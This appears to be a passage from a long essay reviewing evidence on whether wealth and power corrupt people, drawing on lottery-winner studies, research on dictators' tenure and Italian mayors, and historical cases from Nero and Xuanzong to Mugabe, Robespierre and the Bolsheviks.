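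Money explained little of the difference in crime between rich and poor. An extra $100,000 raised a Swedish player's chance of a conviction within seven years by 0.19 percentage points, from an average of 3.77%, which was not statistically significant. The American estimate for imprisonment was also positive but not significant. The economists found no effect on particular kinds of crime or on the chance of becoming a suspect, so winners do not seem to have committed more crimes and avoided conviction by hiring better lawyers. In the earlier version with only Swedish data, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2023) could rule out an effect even one fifth as large as the difference between rich and poor would suggest.

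The study is less decisive about whether winning money increases crime, which matters more to the question of whether money corrupts. Cesarini and colleagues report that their data exclude a reduction of more than 0.11 points. If the interval is symmetrical, it extends upwards to about 0.49 points, or roughly an eighth of the normal rate. A small rise in crime among winners is therefore still possible, though it would be far smaller than the change among the Swiss leaders who gained power. Convictions also miss selfish or cruel acts that are legal.

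### What winners think is right

In 2009 Robert Östling, one of the Swedish economists, proposed a model in which unexpected money leads people to buy more "immoral goods" and then relax their moral views to match. Rustichini and Villeval found a similar kind of self-justification in their games about dividing money. Psychologists had also reported that people of higher social class behave less ethically, which gave the Swedish team another reason to study the question.

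In 2016 the government agency Statistics Sweden sent a long questionnaire to Triss and Kombi players. The invitation letter did not mention lotteries, so that winners would not answer with their winnings in mind. The 3,362 people who responded, 69% of those surveyed, had won $277 million in total. Seven questions asked whether various kinds of behaviour were morally defensible, and Brännlund and colleagues combined the answers into one index.

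An extra $100,000 shifted winners' views 0.005 standard deviations towards leniency, with a standard error of 0.015. The shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a true effect much above 0.03 is unlikely. Winners did not trust other people any more or less, and they did not believe more strongly that success comes from hard work. If anything, they believed it slightly less.

That last result may partly reflect the kind of windfall, since it is difficult to credit hard work for money won on a scratch card. Brännlund and colleagues cite two studies that did find people adjusting their beliefs in a self-serving way, one of squatters who received legal title to their land and one of an Ethiopian housing lottery. One reason for the difference may be that a home changes a poor family's life more than $100,000 changes a Swede's.

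The null result on moral values has other limits. The estimate assumes that each extra $100,000 has the same effect, so a shift of 0.03 standard deviations per $100,000, which the data can barely exclude, would add up to about 0.3 for a million-dollar prize. Very few players won that much. The questionnaire also arrived at least five years after the win, so it could have missed a brief period of looser morals. People can also state principles that they break in practice, as most of the Swiss leaders did. The conviction records help with this last problem, since they show no clear change in behaviour either.

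### What winners think about taxes

People's political opinions shift on a few issues after a lottery win. Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) interviewed 342 people who had won a lottery in an eastern American state between 1983 and 2000. Of the unshared prizes, 83% exceeded $1 million. Winners of larger sums were more hostile to estate taxes and marginally more hostile to redistribution. Their broader views on inequality and government welfare had hardly changed.

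*Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* (Powdthavee and Oswald, 2014) used a British survey that questioned the same people every year, which showed whether a person's politics changed after a lottery win. Winners tended to switch from Labour to the Conservatives, more so after larger wins, and to agree more often that ordinary people already get a fair share of the nation's wealth. Powdthavee told the University of Warwick that people's ethics are flexible.

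The small prizes are a problem for the British result. About 95% of the wins were below £500, and the conclusions depend heavily on 541 larger ones. *The Causal Effects of Wealth on Political Participation and Political Preferences* (2023), an earlier draft of the paper by Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, estimates that those larger wins averaged about £2,700. If so, the British result implies a rightward shift of 1.5 standard deviations per $100,000, against 0.022 in Sweden. An effect that large from prizes this small would be very surprising. A study with so little prize money can detect an effect only if the effect is enormous or chance has inflated it, and chance seems more likely here. The survey also did not record how often people played, so a change in someone's gambling could be mistaken for the effect of winning.

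Powdthavee and Oswald explain their result by self-interest, though in their own model self-interest can push either way. A voter weighs public services against the income left after tax:

*V = g·v(P) + (1 − g)·u(y(1 − t))*

A selfish voter weighs the money they lose to tax against the public services they care about. When their income rises, the same tax rate takes more money, which is a reason to vote for lower taxes. But each pound also matters less to a richer person, which is a reason to mind the tax less. If the value of extra money falls quickly enough as income rises, a windfall should make a selfish voter more left-wing.

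The Swedish results give clearer evidence of self-interest because they are specific. Of 21 policy proposals, prize money clearly affected opinions only on wealth, property and inheritance taxes, and only the wealth-tax result remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. On an index of views about taxing capital, the shift was 0.044 standard deviations per $100,000 won. Views on the capital income tax did not change, and that tax would cost a $100,000 winner about $343 a year, compared with up to $803 for the old wealth tax. Winners were also slightly more supportive of a six-hour working day, usually a left-wing cause in Sweden, which makes sense for people who had cut their own hours.

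The shift also seems to disappear as winners spend the money. Brännlund and colleagues estimate a shift of about 0.11 at the moment of winning, and a smaller one for people who had won longer ago. The trend is not quite statistically significant, and it comes from comparing different winners rather than following the same ones over time. But if the trend is real, these people kept their old values, disliked paying tax on their new fortune, and minded less once they had spent it.

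There is some sign that winners moved to the right more broadly. Support for the four mainstream right-wing parties rose by 1.7 percentage points for every $100,000 won, but the increase falls to 1.1 points and is no longer statistically significant when the nationalist Sweden Democrats are also counted as right-wing. The economists estimate that it would take a prize of $2.3 million to give an average left-winger the views of an average right-winger on taxing capital, or $880,000 counting only the money a winner still has. Winners were no more likely to vote or run for office, so wealth does not seem to have made them want power.

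### Giving money away

In an experiment by Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn (2022), two wealthy donors gave $10,000 each to 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. The recipients became happier than a comparison group that received nothing. Dwyer and colleagues (2023) found that recipients spent, on average, more than $6,400 on purchases that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 in gifts to charity.

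The researchers had asked half of the recipients to share their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private, and expected the public group to be more generous. The two groups gave similar amounts. This is hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' finding that power makes people more helpful in public and perhaps less helpful in private, though even the private group knew the researchers would see what they did. Spending on family and friends counted towards the $6,400, and people who have just received a gift from a stranger may feel they ought to pass some of it on. The experiment doesn't show that the money made anyone more generous than before, but a sudden $10,000 plainly didn't make most of these people stingy.

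### Children and casino payments

A lottery prize arrives once, usually in adulthood, when a person's character has largely settled. The best evidence on a permanent windfall comes from North Carolina, where the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in the 1990s and began sharing the profits among its members. Each adult received about $4,000 a year, regardless of income or behaviour. Researchers were already following Cherokee and non-Cherokee children in the area, so they could compare families that got the money with neighbours who didn't.

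Randall Akee and colleagues (2018) found that the payments improved the children's emotional health and behaviour in adolescence and made them more conscientious and agreeable. The children who started out worst gained most. Relations between parents and within families also improved, and the researchers think this may be how the money helped. An earlier study by Akee's team found that young people in families that got payments committed fewer minor crimes.

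The children's character improved, not just their opportunities. But these were children whose homes became calmer, which is very different from an adult gaining power over others. Cesarini and colleagues caution that the casino may also have improved parents' job prospects, so the payments may not explain the whole change. In their data, parents' lottery winnings had no detectable effect on whether children broke the law.

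### How money differs from power

These findings are fairly good news about human character, but the people studied gained only part of what a ruler gains. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* attributes antisocial effects only to power over others. A lottery prize mostly gives people control over their own lives, such as the freedom to leave a boss, and doesn't oblige anyone to obey them.

Winners can also still be punished. The police can arrest them, and their friends can drop them. A rich person can buy some protection with good lawyers or political donations, but most of these prizes were too small for that. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 comes to about $6,000 a year, which moves a Swedish household up the income distribution by less than 10 percentile points. A prize of about $400,000 would match the difference in take-home pay between a nurse and a doctor, and people don't generally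 expect a nurse who retrains as a doctor to become corrupt.

An inherited business is probably the windfall most like power, because the heir gains employees as well as money. Holtz-Eakin and his colleagues used tax returns to track whether heirs kept working, but the returns had no information about how heirs treated their employees.

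## Do rulers behave worse the longer they stay in office?

The leaders in the Swiss experiment held power for only about fifteen minutes. If power worsens behavior gradually, the effect should appear in long reigns like that of Muammar Gaddafi, who started out as a promising young reformer and ruled Libya for 42 years.

A ruler can get worse in at least three ways. The country may do badly under him, he may enrich himself and his friends, or he may gather power and use it against opponents. These don't have to happen together. A ruler can make his country richer while jailing his opponents, for example. Economic results are the easiest of the three to measure, but they are weak evidence of corruption, since an honest ruler may let the economy decline because he is tired or has run out of ideas.

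### Growth and years in office

Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, collected yearly figures for 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. Their model of economic growth is roughly

*g = γY + βX + δT + ν + ε*

Here *g* is a year's growth in income per person, *Y* is the country's initial income, *X* includes investment, trade and schooling, *T* is the number of years the ruler has been in office, *ν* is the country's fixed features, and *ε* is everything else. The estimate of *δ* was −0.13, so each additional year in office was associated with annual growth 0.13 percentage points lower. At that rate, annual growth would be 2.6 points lower after twenty years, while average growth in the sample was 1.56%.

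Inflation also rose with years in office, and countries became less democratic. On a democracy scale from −10 to 10, a country whose ruler was in his 24th year scored about one point lower than a country that had the same score the year before but a new ruler.

But Papaioannou and van Zanden found no sign that long rule damaged growth in oil-producing countries, where a ruler can live off the oil, or in countries with a long history as states. If long rule damaged growth by changing how the ruler thinks, it should do so in old states too, unless they have institutions that contain the damage.

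Their explanation in 2012 drew on the economist Mancur Olson, who compared a secure dictator to a bandit who settles down among his victims. Because he expects to live off their work for years, he has a reason to leave them enough to keep working. A bandit who expects to move on soon takes everything. On this account, an ageing or threatened dictator starts to plunder because he expects less time in power, and his values may not have changed. *No Country for Old Men*, a study of dictators in 116 countries, supports this account. After allowing for fixed differences between dictators, it finds that economic growth falls as a dictator's time horizon shortens.

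The published version, *The dictator effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2014), instead emphasizes the poor information that reaches dictators and a change in their personality known as the "winner effect". Growth figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Growth can also affect tenure, since booms help incumbents win elections and make coups less likely. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying rulers who died in office from natural causes or accidents. When a ruler dies of a heart attack or in a plane crash, the timing has nothing to do with the economy. They found 57 such deaths with enough data and compared growth in the five years before and after each one. They then squared each change in growth and divided it by the squared change they would expect from that country's ordinary ups and downs. If leaders made no difference,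 these ratios would average about 1.

Jones and Olken compared how much economic growth changed after leaders died in office with the variation expected if leaders had no effect. The ratio of the two variances was 1.31, and they estimate that a leader who is better by one standard deviation adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Among autocrats the ratio was 1.62 and the effect 2.1 points, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Unconstrained rulers seem to matter more, but in both directions, because the average change in growth after a death was almost exactly zero.

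Jones and Olken then used the deaths to test Acton's claim. If long rule made leaders worse, the death of a veteran should help a country more than the death of a newcomer. They found that a leader's tenure did not predict the change in growth after the death, even after they accounted for how autocratic the country was. One of their most dramatic cases was Mozambique, where income per person shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died. Growth was negative throughout his eleven years in power, which doesn't look like slow decay either.

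Jones and Olken mention the result on tenure only briefly, without figures, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 57 deaths. A successor also inherits the effects of what the old ruler did to the country. In *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) report that the death of a dictator who has concentrated great power in his own hands is especially likely to cause a crisis. Such a crisis could hold growth down when the end of a bad reign should have raised it.

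### The rulers who last

In Papaioannou and van Zanden's data, about 89% of rulers remain in office from one year to the next, and at that rate only one in ten would last twenty years. If harsh rulers are better at keeping power, the average ruler still in office will look harsher with each year of tenure, even if no individual changes.

In an invented example, a hundred rulers take office. Eighty are mild and do 2 units of harm a year, and twenty are harsh and do 8. None of them ever changes. Each decade, three quarters of the mild rulers lose office, but only half of the harsh ones do.

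| Year in office | Mild rulers left | Harsh rulers left | Average harm per ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 3.2 |
| 11 | 20 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 21 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

Anyone who plotted the last column would conclude that power corrupts, and would be wrong about every one of these rulers.

Survivorship can also hide corruption. Suppose all hundred rulers start out mild, but half turn harsh in their tenth year and promptly lose power in coups. The rulers still in office in year 11 are all mild, so the average shows no change, even though half of the original group got worse.

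To avoid this problem, a researcher has to follow the same rulers over time or find cases in which something close to chance decided who stayed in office.

### How dictators gather power

Geddes and colleagues scored dictatorships year by year from 1946 to 2010 on eight questions about the ruler's personal power. These include whether he controls the security forces himself, whether he promotes loyal officers or imprisons and kills others without a fair trial, and whether the ruling party's committee merely approves his decisions. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda used these scores in *Personalism in Dictatorships* to trace how 466 dictators gathered power. On average, a dictator's personal control rises quickly in his first years and levels off after about twenty years.

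Escribà-Folch and Timoneda caution that half of all dictators are gone within about five years, so the later part of this curve describes a minority who had already established themselves. Survival also seems to depend on what the curve measures. Of the 466 dictators, 93 took none of the eight steps, and 91 of those lasted only 2.7 years on average. The other two were Leonid Brezhnev, who lasted 18 years in the Soviet Union, and Sangoulé Lamizana, who lasted 14 in Burkina Faso.

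Some of those 91 would probably have taken a step if they had stayed longer. But most dictators who gather power start in their first year. For 166 of them, the first step in civilian politics was to hand out posts according to personal loyalty, and 83% of these did so in their first year. For 139, the first step in the army was to promote loyal officers, and 84% did so in their first year. Long rule is unlikely to be the reason a man packs the army within months of taking over. Either he arrived intending to do it, or he quickly saw that he needed to do it to survive.

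Purges of the army look more like a gradual change. Only seven dictators began with a purge alone, and they lasted less than four years on average. Another 29 purged as their second step, about six years after the first, and lasted 16 years on average. Those 29 had to stay in power long enough to take a second step, so their longer average tenure doesn't show that delaying a purge helps a dictator last.

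Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues found in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* that repression increases as a dictator concentrates power. So repression probably grows with tenure under many of the dictators who last. It is less clear which way survivorship distorts the averages, because Geddes and colleagues found that personal rule makes military-led regimes last longer and party-led regimes collapse sooner.

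### Italian mayors and their builders

Rulers hide what they steal, so good evidence on personal enrichment is scarcer. Coviello and Gagliarducci's *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* is the best study of tenure and corrupt dealing, though it concerns people with much less power than a dictator. It examined 28,058 auctions in which Italian towns hired firms for public works between 2000 and 2005. In these auctions, the town sets a maximum price and firms compete by offering discounts on it.

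Mayors who favour local builders might stay in office longer because the builders help them win elections. Coviello and Gagliarducci therefore compared towns where the sitting mayor narrowly won another term with towns where he narrowly lost and a new mayor took over. Luck largely decides races that close, so the two groups of towns should have been alike before the election.

One more term for a mayor reduced the number of bidders by about 11% and the winning discount by about 6%. A local firm was 5% more likely to win, and the same firm was about 26% more likely to win repeatedly. When Italy limited mayors to two terms in March 1993, it did not count terms served before the reform, so mayors who took office just before it could stay longer than those who took office just after. Comparing these two groups gave similar results.

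The extra cost was small, about €3,400 on an average job worth €540,000. Coviello and Gagliarducci did not show that any mayor took a bribe. They think mayors and builders need time to establish a corrupt relationship. They also found that new mayors are more likely to replace the official who runs the auctions, which may break up existing arrangements. Works finished later under long-serving mayors, which makes it hard to believe that these mayors were paying more for better builders.

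This is convincing evidence that time in office worsens conduct, or at least its results, and survivorship can't easily explain the pattern. It is much weaker evidence that mayors' values change, because the figures would look the same if mayors had been willing to collude from their first day but hadn't yet known whom to trust.

### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a doctor who became British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson argued that power can produce something like an illness. In *Hubris syndrome* (2009), they listed 14 signs, most of which overlap with recognized personality disorders, especially narcissism. A leader meets their criteria if he shows at least three, including at least one of five that they considered unique to the syndrome:

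- identifying himself with the nation or organization
- speaking of himself as "we"
- an unshakeable belief that history or God will vindicate him
- restless, reckless and impulsive behaviour
- such confidence in being morally right that he stops considering cost or practicality

Owen and Davidson thought the syndrome appears after a leader gains power, usually after success and years with few constraints, and tends to fade once the leader loses it. They applied the label to a few modern leaders, including Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush.

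Peter Garrard and colleagues, including Owen, tested the idea in *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome* (2014). They compared how Thatcher and Blair spoke over their years as prime minister with how John Major did, whom Owen and Davidson had not given the diagnosis. Blair used "I", "me" and "sure" more as time went on, which fits a growing self-confidence. But throughout their time in office, Thatcher and Blair used "we" more often relative to "I" than Major ever did. Because that difference was there from the start, it looks more like part of a personality they brought with them than one they acquired. The study covers only three speakers, two of whom already had the diagnosis, so it can illustrate the theory but hardly confirm it. Changes in a prime minister's vocabulary may also reflect changes in what they have to talk about, such as a war.

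Many psychiatrists object to diagnosing people from a distance. Under the "Goldwater rule", the American Psychiatric Association considers it unethical for its members to give a professional opinion on a public figure they have not examined. Owen had also been a political opponent of Thatcher, and he criticized Blair's handling of the Iraq war. Several of the signs depend on whether the observer approves of the outcome. If the occupation of Iraq had gone well, people would probably have seen some of what Owen called recklessness as courage.

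### Nero

Statistical results are little help in judging any one leader, a limit that *Leader Value Added* points out in Jones and Olken's work. Biographies can show how a particular ruler changed, but the most famous examples are famous because they ended badly, so we can't use them to judge how often rulers get worse.

Nero became Roman emperor in AD 54, at sixteen. In a speech that his tutor, the philosopher Seneca, wrote for him, he promised to respect the Senate's traditional role and to keep his household separate from the state. The historian Tacitus, who was no admirer, says in the *Annals* that Nero kept his word. Seneca and Burrus, the commander of the guard, guided the government and restrained Nero's mother, Agrippina, who wanted more of her enemies dead. According to a later writer, the emperor Trajan said that no other emperor came close to Nero's five good years.

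In 59 Nero had his mother killed. Burrus died in 62 and Seneca withdrew from court. In the same year Nero divorced his wife Octavia, banished her and had her killed. In 65, after a failed conspiracy, he ordered Seneca to commit suicide.

Nero seemed to get worse once his advisers were gone, but he may have committed murder well before one of them, Burrus, died. His stepbrother Britannicus, the obvious rival for the throne, collapsed and died at dinner only months into the reign. Nero said the cause was epilepsy, but the ancient historians accused him of murder. Much of the early moderation also came from two older advisers, and Nero was an adolescent when his reign began. His values may have changed, or he may have outgrown the people who were restraining him.

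The sources on Nero are very hostile. Tacitus and Suetonius wrote about half a century after his death, and Cassius Dio about a century after them. Tacitus warned that writers had lied about Nero out of fear while he was alive and out of hatred once he was dead. Some of the crimes may be inventions, but the deaths of so many people close to him are hard to dismiss.

### Xuanzong

Emperor Xuanzong of China's Tang dynasty, who reigned from 712 to 756, ruled well at first and badly later. In his early years he employed frank and capable chief ministers, such as Yao Chong and Song Jing, and replaced them every few years. When courtiers remarked that he had grown thin since appointing an especially critical minister, he supposedly replied that he was thinner but the empire was fatter. He also had palace jewels and brocades burned as a rebuke to luxury.

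From the mid-730s Emperor Xuanzong left more and more of the government to Li Linfu, a chief minister who discouraged criticism and stayed in office until his death in the winter of 752–753. In 737 Xuanzong had three of his sons put to death after accusations of a plot. In the 740s he took as his consort Yang Guifei, who had been another son's wife, and her relatives rose to high office. He let a frontier general, An Lushan, command three armies at once. An Lushan rebelled in 755, and Xuanzong, by then about seventy, fled his capital and lost the throne to his son.

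His government clearly got worse, but mostly through neglect. He had already used violence early in his time in power, helping to destroy one faction of his family in a palace coup in 710 and forcing his aunt, Princess Taiping, to her death in 713. Frontier wars had also led the state to rely on professional armies whose generals held long commands, which made a rebellion dangerous whatever the emperor's character.

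Scholar-officials wrote court histories, such as Sima Guang's *Zizhi Tongjian* (finished in 1084), partly to instruct emperors. These histories are biased towards a moral lesson, though not especially hostile to Xuanzong. The story of a ruler who prospers while he listens to honest officials and falls when he prefers a flatterer and a beautiful woman suited their purpose well. The historians may have made his early years tidier than they were, and put too much of the blame for his fall on Li Linfu and Yang Guifei.

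### Mugabe

Robert Mugabe came to power in Zimbabwe in 1980, after a long war against white minority rule. In his speeches that spring he told white Zimbabweans that the wrongs of the past should be forgiven and forgotten. He acted on this by keeping the white general Peter Walls as head of the armed forces, appointing white ministers, and giving a cabinet post to his rival Joshua Nkomo, whose support came largely from the Ndebele people of Matabeleland.

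In October of the same year, he arranged for North Korea to train a new army unit, the Fifth Brigade, which answered to him outside the normal chain of command. In February 1982 the government announced that it had found hidden weapons on properties belonging to Nkomo's party, and Mugabe dismissed Nkomo. Armed dissidents, some of them supported by South Africa, were active in Matabeleland. In January 1983 the Fifth Brigade entered the region and began killing civilians on a large scale. Estimates of the dead usually range from 10,000 to 20,000. The worst of the killing was over by the end of 1984, and in 1987 Nkomo's party agreed to merge with Mugabe's.

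The worst killing under Mugabe began less than three years into his 37-year rule. The economic decline that Papaioannou and van Zanden chart came much later. Zimbabwe's inflation rose over his tenure until it exceeded their scale after 27 years. Judging Mugabe by the economy would therefore date his corruption too late, probably to the wrong decade.

Mugabe was reconciling with white Zimbabweans while he prepared a force that he would use against the supporters of Nkomo, another former enemy, so he did not start out forgiving and turn repressive later. White Zimbabweans owned much of the economy and could no longer win an election, whereas Nkomo led a party with its own voters and former guerrillas. The reconciliation may have been sincere, but it was also useful to Mugabe and carried little political risk.

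Western hostility to Mugabe doesn't cast much doubt on the Matabeleland killings. Western coverage of him became very hostile after his supporters began seizing white-owned farms in 2000, and this can color how people see his early years. But Western governments played down the killings when they happened, and the main evidence comes from survivors whom two Zimbabwean organizations interviewed for *Breaking the Silence* (1997). One of them, a Catholic human rights commission, had earlier documented the white government's abuses.

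### Long-serving rulers who did not get worse

Some rulers improve. In 43 BC the future emperor Augustus and two allies published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. After defeating his last serious rival in 31 BC, he ruled for more than forty years and was much gentler. Seneca, in an essay on mercy written for the young Nero, called this gentleness worn-out cruelty. Augustus may also have had less reason to kill, because few of his rivals were left.

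Others stay much the same. Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, and the country grew much richer throughout. His government detained opponents without trial in 1963 and again in 1987, so its harshness did not come from long rule. Tage Erlander governed Sweden for 23 years without becoming noticeably corrupt or oppressive.

How many rulers get worse over a long tenure depends on what counts as getting worse. If Jones and Olken are right about tenure, long-serving leaders are, on average, no worse for economic growth than other leaders. But if getting worse means gathering personal power, very few long-serving dictators avoid it. Brezhnev and Lamizana are two who did. Even such restraint does not guarantee good government, since the Soviet economy stagnated in Brezhnev's later years and he sent an army into Afghanistan. Lamizana allowed contested elections, and he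 lost power to a coup in 1980.

Long-serving leaders whose behavior stayed steady are easier to find in democracies. But Erlander had to keep winning elections and the support of parliament, so his record is weak evidence of how he would have behaved without those constraints.

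## What became of revolutionaries' founding values once they governed?

Unlike most people, revolutionaries often write down what they would do with power before they have any. Many of their pamphlets and speeches survive, so historians can compare what they promised with what they did.

When revolutionaries governed in ways that differed from their founding values, they may have given up their goal, kept it but used worse methods to reach it, or wanted something else from the beginning. Their conduct alone rarely shows which of these happened, but what they said at each stage sometimes helps.

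### Which revolutions to count

Famous revolutions are as biased a sample as famous rulers, so a fairer test starts with lists that political scientists compiled for other purposes.

In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, Levitsky and Way (2022) examine why some dictatorships last so long. They define a social revolution as a violent overthrow of a regime from below, in which the state collapses and the new rulers rapidly transform society. They count twenty regimes since 1900 that began this way, including those in Russia, Mexico, Iran and Rwanda. All twenty were authoritarian. Of the revolutionary regimes, 71% survived at least thirty years, compared with 19% of other autocracies. Nine of the twenty were still in power when the book came out.

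The twenty-out-of-twenty result largely follows from how Levitsky and Way chose their cases. They picked them from a list of 355 autocracies, so a revolution that led straight to democracy could not have qualified. They also counted only governments that tried to remake society by force, which they consider incompatible with liberal democracy. Their finding about survival is more informative, since it means that revolutionaries who establish a dictatorship in this way are unusually hard to remove.

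Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan used a broader list for their 2011 book on civil resistance. Its first chapter, *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, describes 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a regime, expel an occupier or secede. A campaign succeeded if it achieved its full aims within a year of its peak and had clearly helped to bring about the result. Bartkowski (2017), who works for an organization that supports research on civil resistance, summarizes how often the country was a democracy five years after the campaign ended:

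| | Campaign succeeded | Campaign failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 57% | 35% |
| Violent | 6% | 4% |

Campaigners who failed never governed, yet among them (right-hand column) nonviolent campaigns still lead violent ones by 31 percentage points, compared with 51 points among the winners. Much of the winners' gap therefore probably comes from something other than how they behaved in office. Countries where huge crowds can organize peacefully may already be closer to democracy, and many of the violent campaigns were full-scale wars. Bartkowski prefers the explanation that nonviolent campaigns help a country even when they fail, and both explanations could be true.

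Democracies also last longer after nonviolent campaigns than after violent ones. A study of 112 new democracies between 1955 and 2006, summarized by the War Prevention Initiative, found a median survival of 47 years where a nonviolent campaign had helped bring down the old regime and five years where a violent one had.

None of these figures measures anyone's values, and the people who make a revolution often don't end up governing. In Egypt, mass protests forced Hosni Mubarak to resign in February 2011. Two years of power struggles followed, then a military coup, the massacre of hundreds of protesters, and a regime that the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2022) considers in some ways more brutal than Mubarak's. Most of the protesters never governed, so they had no chance to betray their principles in office. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and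 Their Aftermath*, which covers 36 successful revolts since 1945, finds that the new regime was more likely to be democratic where the army had done least to topple the old one.

### Robespierre

On 30 May 1791 Maximilien Robespierre, a provincial lawyer in France's first revolutionary assembly, asked his colleagues to abolish the death penalty, but they kept it. In *On the Death Penalty* he argued that it is unjust and causes more crime than it prevents. He accepted that outside society, a man with only his own strength may kill an attacker. But a prisoner who faces the whole of society is a beaten enemy, he said, and people call a victor who kills his captives a barbarian. He added that even the best judges make mistakes and nobody can make amends to the dead.

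Eighteen months later, Louis XVI was a prisoner and France was a republic at war with Austria and Prussia. On 3 December 1792, Robespierre told the new assembly, the Convention, that the king should die without a trial. He reminded his listeners of his earlier stand and said he still abhorred the death penalty. He argued that society never needs it for ordinary crimes because it has other ways to make a criminal harmless. But he said a dethroned king was different, because his very name brought war on the country and neither prison nor exile would end the danger. He also argued that a nation that rises against a tyrant returns to the state of nature in its dealings with him, so the tyrant has no claim on its courts.

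Robespierre's call for the king's death was less of a reversal than it seems. His 1791 speech against the death penalty had allowed killing in self-defence outside society, and he now argued that the king was outside society. But Louis was in prison, which made him the kind of captive the 1791 speech had protected. Robespierre also objected that a trial might end in an acquittal, which would put the Revolution in the wrong, whereas in 1791 he had worried about judges convicting the innocent.

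By February 1794 the exception covered far more people. In *On the Moral and Political Principles of Domestic Policy*, Robespierre told the Convention that society owes protection only to peaceable citizens, and that "the only citizens in the Republic are the republicans." He counted royalists and conspirators as strangers or enemies, along with two factions of revolutionaries, one of which he thought too moderate and the other too extreme. He mocked colleagues who insisted on strict proof, as if conspiracies were private lawsuits. That spring the government executed the leaders of both factions, including Camille Desmoulins, a school friend of Robespierre's. In June, with his support, the Convention passed a law that deprived defendants of lawyers and limited juries to acquittal or death. The Paris tribunal then sent more people to the guillotine in seven weeks than it had in the previous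 fourteen months.

Robespierre opposed the death penalty but made an exception for the king when he was one deputy among hundreds. Almost eight months later, in July 1793, he joined the Committee of Public Safety, the executive body that directed the war and the repression. Executive power can't explain why he first made the exception, though it may help explain why he kept widening it.

*Contabilità numerica delle vittime e recenti definizioni del Terrore*, a University of Trieste course reader, sets the standard count of the Terror's victims, published by the American historian Donald Greer in 1935, beside later historians' figures. Greer found 16,594 death sentences and estimated 35,000 to 40,000 deaths in total, including executions without trial and deaths in prison. He largely left out the Vendée, a region of western France where a rebellion and its suppression killed about 170,000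 inhabitants, according to a recent estimate by Jacques Hussenet and his team.

About 28% of the people whose death sentences Greer counted were peasants and 31% were workers, while only 8% were nobles. A decree of March 1793 against armed rebels led to more executions than all the other laws together. Six departments had no executions. Most of the killing therefore happened in areas of civil war, and Robespierre did not direct most of it. The historian Jean-Clément Martin argues that there was never a "system of Terror", and that the men who overthrew Robespierre invented the idea to blame him.

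The timing fits less well with the view that danger caused the harshness. Timothy Tackett, another historian in the Trieste reader, points out that deaths peaked in late 1793, when the main uprisings had collapsed or were on the defensive. The worst weeks in Paris came in June and July 1794, while French armies were winning.

Robespierre apparently never gave up his stated goal. In 1794 he still described it as the peaceful enjoyment of liberty, and even his enemies rarely accused him of taking money. World History Encyclopedia's *Robespierre & the Death Penalty* cautions that nobody can know his true motives. But if his speeches are a fair guide, he accepted worse and worse means to that goal, and justified them by narrowing the group of people entitled to liberty. The Convention arrested him on 27 July 1794 and had him guillotined the next day, without a trial.

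### The Bolsheviks

In the summer of 1917, Vladimir Lenin wrote *The State and Revolution* while hiding from arrest. He led the Bolsheviks, the most radical of Russia's main socialist parties. In the book he argued that workers should smash the existing state and replace its army with the armed people. Voters should be able to recall any official at any time, and no official should earn more than a worker. Eventually the state would wither away. Lenin also thought the workers would have to suppress their former exploiters by force, but he expected this to be fairly easy because a large majority would be holding down a small minority.

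The day after the Bolsheviks took power in autumn 1917, the congress of soviets (elected councils of workers and soldiers) abolished the death penalty at the front. Leon Trotsky recalled in 1924 that Lenin was furious when he heard, and asked how anyone could make a revolution without firing squads. Trotsky had by then publicly defended terror himself, so he had a reason to remember Lenin that way. If he was right, Lenin never believed in abolishing the death penalty, though other Bolsheviks did.

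Two days after taking power, the Bolshevik government gave itself authority to close hostile newspapers and promised the measure would be temporary. In December it founded the Cheka, a political police force. The Bolsheviks had long demanded elections for a Constituent Assembly, but they won only about a quarter of the vote when the elections were held. They let the assembly meet once, in January 1918, then shut it down. Lenin said the soviets were a higher form of democracy, which is at least consistent with the contempt for parliaments in his book, so liberals who had thought he wanted an assembly had misunderstood him.

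The Cheka began shooting people without trial in February 1918, and the courts regained the death penalty in June. By then the Bolsheviks were fighting a civil war against the White armies. The government proclaimed a Red Terror in September, after separate attacks killed the head of the Petrograd Cheka and wounded Lenin. In January 1920, with the Whites apparently beaten, it abolished the death penalty again outside the war zones. Victor Serge, a writer who worked for the Bolsheviks, reported that the Cheka shot hundreds of prisoners in Petrograd and Moscow the night before the decree took effect. The penalty returned in May, during a war with Poland. The attempt at abolition suggests that some leaders saw executions as an emergency measure. But if Serge's account is accurate, the Cheka's men had come to see them as their normal work. One of its chiefs said it had shot 12,733 people in three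 years, a figure most historians consider far too low.

Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-born Marxist, wrote a perceptive early criticism of the Bolsheviks from a German prison in 1918. In *The Russian Revolution* she supported their seizure of power and said that nobody could expect perfect democracy from a party in such desperate circumstances. But if the Constituent Assembly was out of date, she asked, why not elect a new one? She argued that freedom only for a government's supporters is no freedom, and that without elections, a free press and open debate, a few party leaders would end up ruling through a bureaucracy. She thought the real danger was that Lenin and Trotsky would turn what circumstances had forced on them into a principle.

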